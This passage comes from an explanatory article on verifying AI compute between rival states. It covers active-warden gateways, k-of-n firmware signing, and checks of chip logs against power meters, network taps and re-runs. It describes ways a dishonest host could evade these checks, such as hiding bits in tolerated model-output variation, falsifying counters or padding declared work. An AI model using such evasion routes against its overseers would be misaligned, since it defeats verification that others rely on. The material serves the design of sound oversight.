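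2. A filter called an active warden overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could hide a message, using these random numbers or fixed values. It also holds packets for a few milliseconds and releases them on a schedule, so that their timing reveals much less.
3. A processor that the inspector trusts hashes the contents of the packets.
4. The hash passes through a device that the host trusts, which receives it and sends it again. This removes any message hidden in the timing or other properties of the light.
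5. Splitters give each side a copy of the other's output. The host recomputes the hash and checks that nothing else is going to the inspector. The inspector's processor checks that the host's device passed the hash on unchanged.

Both sides can also watch the warden's output to confirm that it used the agreed random numbers. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the host sends the original data to a guarded facility. The facility re-runs the declared computation and reports whether it would have produced that data. The formula used for sampled chips also gives the number of checks needed here.

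Each piece of data has only one correct hash, so the host can calculate what the inspector's processor should send and does not have to trust the processor. With the ECDSA signatures discussed earlier, the host could not tell whether a valid signature also carried a hidden message.

The same arrangement would help a host that fears leaks from logging firmware. If each log entry left the building over a fibre with a splitter, the host could keep a copy of everything the inspector received. But the splitter would not let the inspector check the count, because the inspector would still have no independent value to compare it with.

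Both sides still have to trust the splitters, the guards around the building and the facility that re-runs the data. Each side also needs a processor it trusts, and Cankaya acknowledges that securing the supply chain of a complex processor takes years, even for a single government. A country without a chip industry would have to rely on an ally's.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that redundant machines also recompute results and check each other in the facility where inspectors evaluate the data. Both sides would then need to trust only analogue parts that they can inspect.

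### What the gateway would miss

Cankaya and colleagues have tested the design only in a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, more than 2,500 times as much. They note that other engineers have already built wardens and similar components that run at such speeds, but nobody has shown that the combination works.

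The largest remaining leak in the design is through the AI model's answers. Re-running a model can give slightly different results because of rounding, so the facility has to tolerate small differences. A dishonest host could choose among the tolerated answers to send a hidden message at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). In the worst case, with all 200,000 GPUs in a cluster fully busy and each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the host could send 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Some AI developers have already published software that makes the calculations exactly repeatable, which could largely close the leak.

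The host could also fake hardware failures and hide information by choosing where to cut off answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would carry only about a thousand bits a day. They do not limit hidden messages in incoming data, such as users' prompts.

The gateway cannot detect a secret computation inside the data centre. It can only make the results harder to get out, but the answer to an important question might fit in a thousand bits. It also cannot detect a radio transmitter, a signal sent through the power lines or a second data centre that the host never declared, so inspectors would have to look for these separately.

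### Two signatures out of three

In all three designs, someone eventually has to change the firmware. Petrie and Aarne would program the chip to accept an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. The chip hashes the new firmware, checks each signature against its list of public keys, and counts the valid signatures, ignoring duplicates.

Suppose the United States, China and Switzerland each hold a signing key, and chips run only firmware signed by at least two of them. The US government secretly orders the vendor to halve the counts logged by chips in American data centres. The vendor writes the firmware and the United States signs it, but the chips reject it without a second signature. China and Switzerland would compile the source themselves before signing, so they would notice the halving. The vendor can't bypass them as long as the boot ROM enforces the two-signature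 rule.

If k of n states must approve each firmware version, k states have to cooperate to approve a malicious version, and n − k + 1 can block a good one by refusing.

| Signatures required out of three | States needed to approve a malicious version | States needed to block a repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that lets a host freeze the usage counter. The vendor writes a repair in two days, and the United States signs it at once. China suspects that the repair contains other changes and wants three weeks to study it. Switzerland has only a small team and is waiting for an outside laboratory to review it. Every chip remains vulnerable until China or Switzerland also signs. All three governments have learned about the flaw from the repair, and until then any of them could exploit it in its own data centres.

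The rule can fail in other ways:

- The United States could persuade or pressure Switzerland into signing a malicious version. It could also steal the Swiss key.
- If China left the agreement, the other two would both have to sign every update, and either could block one.
- Two states could approve an update that removes the third from the list of signers. Changes to the list should therefore need all three signatures, although a state that lost its key could then prevent the others from replacing it.
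- A host could reinstall last year's firmware, which still has two valid signatures. Petrie and Aarne's sample code checks only the signatures, so the chip also needs the rollback protection they recommend elsewhere.
- A host could simply not install the repair. Attestation would reveal this, and the inspector could then reject its log entries.

Petrie and Aarne describe a way to force hosts to update firmware by making each chip stop working unless it regularly receives a licence that names a minimum firmware version. Whoever issues the licences could then shut the chips down remotely, which is what hosts fear. Petrie and Aarne also consider a basic version of the rules that nobody can revoke, so that the chips keep working during a dispute. But if that version has a security flaw, nobody can repair it without the users' cooperation.

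As a compromise, one state's signature could activate a repair for two weeks, during which the chip would mark each log entry as provisional. This would also let a malicious repair run for two weeks, so hosts should have the right to switch off the affected chips instead of installing it. The AI-written proofs described earlier could shorten the review if the specification had not changed.

### Checking the count against power and network records

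The designs differ most in how much they rely on the chip. Baker and colleagues note that if inspectors could trust the chip's counters, they would not need outside sensors to estimate how much computation the chip did. Cankaya and colleagues designed their system to work without trusted hardware because they consider it so hard to establish. An inspector could also treat the log as one untrusted source and check whether it is consistent with the other sources.

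Power and network records put limits on the true count:

`operations needed for the outputs ≤ true count ≤ operations the power could support`

A host might use 10,000 A100s for a day to answer users' questions with a model of 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or 4 × 10^10. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, the day's output needs about 6.9 × 10^22 operations. If the log showed half as many, inspectors could use the gateway's record to prove it false, provided the host had declared the right model. They could test whether it had by re-running a few answers.

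Training is harder to check. Very little data leaves the building during a training run, so the lower limit it sets on the amount of computation is close to zero. A power meter would show that 10,000 chips were busy, but not how much arithmetic they did, because a chip that spends much of its time waiting for data can still draw a lot of power. If a run reached 40% of the chips' peak rate and the firmware halved the count, the log would show 20%, which the host could blame on inefficient code.

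The inspector would then have to re-run randomly chosen parts of the training. If the host had declared its real program, the re-run would show twice as many operations as the log. If it had declared a smaller program to match the log, the re-run would finish too quickly. Baker and colleagues warn that a host could pad the declared program with work it never did, or claim to have run the same job several times. They list possible checks for these tricks, but researchers have done few experiments on this kind of verification.

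| What the host does | Power meter | Record of outgoing data | Re-running samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops the counter for an hour | Shows a busy chip | Shows outputs, if there were any | Gives the missing count if the host declares the work |
| Halves the count while answering users | Could look like slow code | Shows too many outputs for the count | Confirms the model's size |
| Halves the count during training | Could look like slow code | Shows very little | Likely to expose it, unless the host pads the declared work |
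| Trains in an undeclared data centre | Shows nothing | Shows nothing | Shows nothing |

The meter has to be on the power supply and in a sealed case, because the accelerator's own power readings come from the vendor's firmware. Petrie and Aarne note that detailed power readings can help identify the type of work a chip is doing. A host that wants to keep this private might agree to averages over several minutes but not to readings every millisecond.

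Network taps inside the cluster would show more of a training run. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* proposes making each tap simple enough to inspect, letting the host monitor its output through a splitter, and doing the analysis on a separate cluster. Baker and colleagues calculate that recording everything from one tap would fill a one-terabyte disk within about ten seconds, so the taps would have to record random samples. They say it is an unsolved problem to tell from these samples whether a cluster ran only the program its owner declared.

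For accelerators already in use, the inspector should treat the log as an untrusted source. The log is still useful because it is detailed and easy to collect, and a host that falsifies it has to keep the false figures consistent with the meters, the traffic and the declared programs. For new accelerators, a small open logging block would be worth the effort, mainly because outside measurements of training leave so much room for error. The inspector should still keep the outside meters, since they would be its best protection against an undiscovered flaw in the block.

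Baker and colleagues want both kinds of evidence, and Cankaya and colleagues accept that transparent chips would make their system stronger. The two groups differ mainly on what can be ready first.

### Prototypes and money

None of these designs appears to exist yet as a complete device. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power readings. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months, with parts costing less than the engineers' time. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined that used confidential computing for safety tests, but these parties are not as hostile to each other as rival states.

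In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that a full flexHEG system would cost $10 million to $100 million to develop. Designing the guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, and adapting a tamper-evident enclosure would take another 2 to 10. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but expected it to take two to four years even if the parts were easy to integrate.

Baker and colleagues identified much less funding. Funders granted $4.1 million for flexHEG research in 2024, and in 2025 they announced that they expected to provide $2 million to $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms of all kinds, including some unrelated to verification. Baker and colleagues would spend new money first on pilot projects and then on having the best available experts, possibly from intelligence agencies, attack the devices, all before anyone manufactured them in quantity.
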